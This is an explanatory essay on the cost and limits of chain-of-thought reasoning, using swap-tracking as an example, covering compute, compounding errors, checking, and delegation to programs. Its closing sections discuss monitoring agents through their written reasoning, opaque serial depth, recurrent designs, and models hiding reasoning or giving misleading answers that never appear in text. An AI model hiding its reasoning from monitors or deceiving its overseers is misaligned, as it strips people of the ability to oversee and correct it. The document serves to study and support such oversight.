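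Attention adds computation that grows faster than the length of the list. Each new token attends to every token before it, so with P input tokens and T generated tokens, an attention head makes about PT + T²/2 comparisons while generating the chain. Here each term is 50 million, for a total of 100 million. Doubling the list to 2,000 swaps doubles both P and T, so the total rises to 400 million.

On short lists this growth hardly matters. A model of standard design with 60 layers and vectors of 6,400 entries has about 30 billion weights. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 60 billion, plus about 1.5 million operations across all the layers for each earlier token it attends to. During the 1,000-swap chain, the average token has 10,000 others before it, so attention adds 15 billion operations, a quarter of the work on the weights. Attention equals the work on the weights at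 about 4,000 swaps and exceeds it on longer lists. Frontier models reduce this computation with sparse attention, in which a token attends to only some of the earlier ones, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*.

The quadratic growth is also avoidable for swaps, because the model doesn't need earlier orders once it has the latest one. It could work through 100 swaps, clear its context, and start again with only the latest order and the next 100 swaps. Ten such blocks need about 10 million comparisons per head instead of 100 million, and the total grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

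An ordinary program keeps the five items in an array and exchanges two entries for each swap. Each exchange takes a few machine instructions, so the program finishes 1,000 swaps in microseconds. The model in the example performs about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to write its chain of thought, roughly a hundred billion times as many as the program.

Most of that gap comes from the computation each token requires rather than the number of tokens. In Li and colleagues' simulation of ordinary programs, a program that sorts n items in about n log n steps, without multiplying, becomes a chain of only about n(log n)² tokens. But the model does arithmetic with all its active weights for each token.

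### One mistake spoils the answer

If each step is right with probability p, mistakes are independent and nobody repairs them, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A list ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower for the same chance of success.

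Tracking swaps fits this formula better than most tasks do. Two different orders stay different after the same swap, so correct steps never remove an earlier mistake. Only a second mistake can cancel the first, and it would do so by chance.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that, because errors compound, transformers may be inherently limited on problems with many steps. They trained GPT-3 to write out the steps of multiplication and other tasks. The model was almost perfect on problems like those in its training data but failed on deeper ones, and they concluded that writing out steps could not solve the underlying difficulty.

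The arithmetic still holds, but p has risen a great deal since then. In Dai and Fan's tests, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on tracked at least 700 swaps, meaning it was right more than half the time at that length. Allowing for lucky guesses among the four locations, this implies that it made a mistake on at most one swap in about 640, unless it also corrected some of its mistakes.

### Checking and repair

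Taking a majority vote at each step can reduce errors. If three copies of the model each have an error rate of 0.1% per step, and their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong on about three steps in a million. A chain of 1,000 steps is then right 99.7% of the time, but takes three times the computation.

On long lists, voting only on the final answer works much less well than voting at each step. At 10,000 steps, only one chain in 22,000 would be right, so it would take tens of thousands of chains to get two correct ones. Voting at each step would still give the right answer about 97% of the time. Neither method helps with mistakes that all the chains share, such as misreading unusual notation.

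Checking can take less compute than voting, because a model can check a finished chain in parallel even though it had to write the chain in sequence. Each order depends only on the previous order and one swap, so a single pass can compare all 1,000 steps with their neighbours at once. He and colleagues make this point about process reward models, which grade the steps of another model's reasoning.

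Suppose the checker is perfect, the writer's error rate is 0.1% per step, and the writer restarts from the first mistake. If the work is checked only at the end of 1,000 steps, the writer has to rewrite about 500 steps on average. Checking every 100 steps reduces this to about 50, or 5% more tokens, plus the computation for ten checks. These figures are the best case, because real checkers make mistakes and a model that gives the same output every time would repeat its error.

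The method depends on the chain having no large gaps. If the model writes only its final order, a checker has to solve the whole problem to grade it. He and colleagues conclude that a one-pass checker cannot grade a step that skips more sequential work than one pass can do. Shortening a chain therefore makes it harder to check.

A model can also correct its own mistakes without a separate checker. The small models that Zhang, Du and colleagues trained on faulty chains usually did so, but they could recover the right product from a nearby vector. If a mistake begins inside the model's own computation, there may be no correct copy to recover.

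### Budgets, hardware and shorter chains

Any fixed limit on generated tokens also limits the length of the list a model can handle. A model that may write 128,000 tokens can cover 12,800 swaps at ten tokens each. Combining several swaps per step would raise that number, but only so far. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed budget is enough for every list, though mistakes would probably make most answers wrong long before a large budget ran out. A service with one price cap for all questions will still tend to fail on the longest ones.

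Adding chips can divide up the arithmetic of each pass or allow more questions to be processed at once, but it does not remove the wait between steps, because token 5,000 still depends on token 4,999. When a chain goes through the list from left to right, the only way to shorten that wait is to make each pass faster.

The swaps can be processed in parallel, however. Ten copies of the model could each take 100 swaps and work out their combined effect on ABCDE. Each copy would write 1,000 tokens, and one of them could then combine the ten results in about 100 more. This would cut the delay from 100 seconds to 11 and barely change the total number of tokens. Merging the swaps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one remains, would take ten rounds, or about one second of writing, with up to 500 copies running at once.

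Developers also try to save tokens by shortening or removing chains. Some prompt the model to write as little as possible, and some train it to stop at its first correct answer. Others gradually remove the chain during training until the model answers directly. A model trained this way answers in one pass, so it has the same limit as any other one-pass model, even if it learned from perfect chains.

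He and colleagues bound the model's accuracy for the cases in between. If a shallow circuit could write the model's chains of thought on all but a fraction λ of the inputs, the model's accuracy is at most λ plus the best accuracy of a shallow circuit. For long lists from A5, that best accuracy is about 1/60 under the usual assumption. A model whose chains a shallow circuit could write on 90% of the lists would therefore be right at most about 12% of the time.

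They conclude that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens. This is correct if "a few" means a number that stays the same as the list grows, but the chain for 1,000 swaps can still be made much shorter. Using a single token for each order would cut it from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 without making any step harder. Merrill and Sabharwal's 24-layer models tracked about 310 permutations in one pass, so four written orders might in principle be enough for a model of that size. In practice, models need a longer chain to learn the task than the theorem requires. The small models that He and colleagues trained to write only every second product never got above chance.

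### Handing the swaps to a program

A model that can run code can instead write a program to track the swaps. The program might take 100 tokens, or one second at the speed assumed above. If it can read the list of swaps from a file, the length of the list hardly matters. Neither does compounding error, because a correct program gives the right order even after a million swaps, and the model is no less likely to write a correct one when the list is longer.

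Writing a program saves fewer tokens if the model has to copy the list into it. At five tokens per swap, copying 1,000 swaps takes 5,000 tokens, half as many as the chain. A single copying error can still make the answer wrong. But the model can copy each swap without knowing the result of earlier ones, so several instances of the model could each copy part of the list, and another program could compare the copy with the original.

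The circuit bound does not apply to the combined system, because an ordinary computer does the sequential work. The model only has to recognize the task and write down the rule. This is easy for a list of swaps but harder for a story in which people trade coins, because the events must be translated before a program can follow them. Language models usually interpret single events well but combine them badly, so the model could translate each sentence into a swap and the program could apply the swaps. This works less well for an event such as "she gave it back", which the model can interpret only if it knows the current state.

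### Deciding when to reason

A chain of 10,000 tokens is a waste if the model would have given the same answer in one. If nine out of ten questions need no chain, a system that always identified them correctly would average about 1,000 tokens per question instead of 10,000. Some products use this idea. For example, He and colleagues describe Jev, a model that gives a probability for every possible answer in one pass and is meant for jobs such as classification and routing.

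The difficulty is knowing which questions those are. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted the problems in three benchmarks by a rough count of the steps they need, such as equations or calculator operations. These are the results for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Direct answer, fewest steps | Direct answer, most steps | With chain, fewest steps | With chain, most steps |
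|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 45.5% | 15.4% | 88.3% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 54.2% | 7.1% | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 28.6% | 0% | 95.2% | 86.2% |

Direct answers became much less accurate as the number of steps grew, while accuracy with a chain of thought fell only slightly. But the chain of thought also helped a great deal on the problems with the fewest steps. Evidently, this model can't always solve a problem in one pass, even if the problem is counted as one equation or one calculator operation.

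Circuit classes are no better as a practical guide. In theory, one pass is enough to follow a 60-hour clock, but Qwen3 scored close to chance on a task of that kind when filler replaced its chain. A developer can get a more useful answer by measuring how accurate a particular model is on a particular kind of problem with and without a chain. In the example, an unnecessary chain wastes ten cents, while skipping a necessary one gives a wrong answer.

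### What the written steps offer a reader

Developers use chains of thought to oversee AI agents, often by having a second model read the agent's reasoning and watch its actions. The depth limit gives this practice some support, because if a task needs more sequential work than one pass can do, intermediate results have to go through the generated tokens, where a reader can look for them.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest series of dependent operations a model can do between one readable result and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the readable results are the tokens, so this depth covers a single pass. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for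 the largest.

These numbers are not counts of reasoning steps. They count elementary operations on pairs of numbers, and adding up 1,024 numbers already takes ten in a row. Sheffield and colleagues use a similar measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer,

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in a vector, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 60-layer model from the cost example has a depth of about 5,000 when it reads 15,000 tokens. Its depth stays there however many tokens it writes. If it fed vectors back to itself for 10,000 steps instead of writing, the figure would be about 50 million.

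Sheffield and colleagues found that no open-weight model with an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Recurrent layers can increase it. Kimi-K3, which uses Gated DeltaNet layers, has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. Such designs could remove the need for a model to write for 10,000 passes, but readers may then have no text to read.

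Even without recurrence, the depth limit only requires a successful chain to contain information, not to present it honestly or in plain language. Training could also make a model's text harder to read without changing the model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to ignore such changes so that developers can calculate it before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite encouraging tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. They also warn that training a model specifically to hide its reasoning would probably succeed in the end.

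The limit also applies only to long computations. A model must write something down to follow 1,000 swaps in order, but a decision to give a misleading answer may take very few steps and need not appear in the text.

How much a model can do without writing out intermediate steps depends on training as well as depth, and recent models can do more. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model tested could solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, so they don't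 show how many dependent steps the model performed.

Part of the increase may come from depth. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes reports that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly. Several researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays the related argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once.

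That defence is sound, since total depth matters more than whether the weights repeat, but doubling the depth can make a large difference. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on A5, each doubling of the tracked length took 4.8 more layers. If that trend continued, going from 24 layers to 48 would raise the tracked length from about 310 permutations to about 10,000. This is a long extrapolation, and it applies only to tasks in which a model can merge steps. When the steps must be done one at a time, doubling the depth allows about twice as many.

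Better training can also let a model of the same depth reason more without writing it out. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models do more without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architecture changes had the same effect. The swap experiments suggest that better training could use existing layers more fully. With the right weights, 80 layers could handle inputs of hundreds of thousands of symbols, but trained models track far less.

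Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the depth of their models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants them to publish how models' ability to work without written reasoning changes with perplexity. The two requests complement each other. Before training starts, a depth figure would reveal a switch to long chains of vectors, but it wouldn't show whether a model later learned to do more with the same layers.
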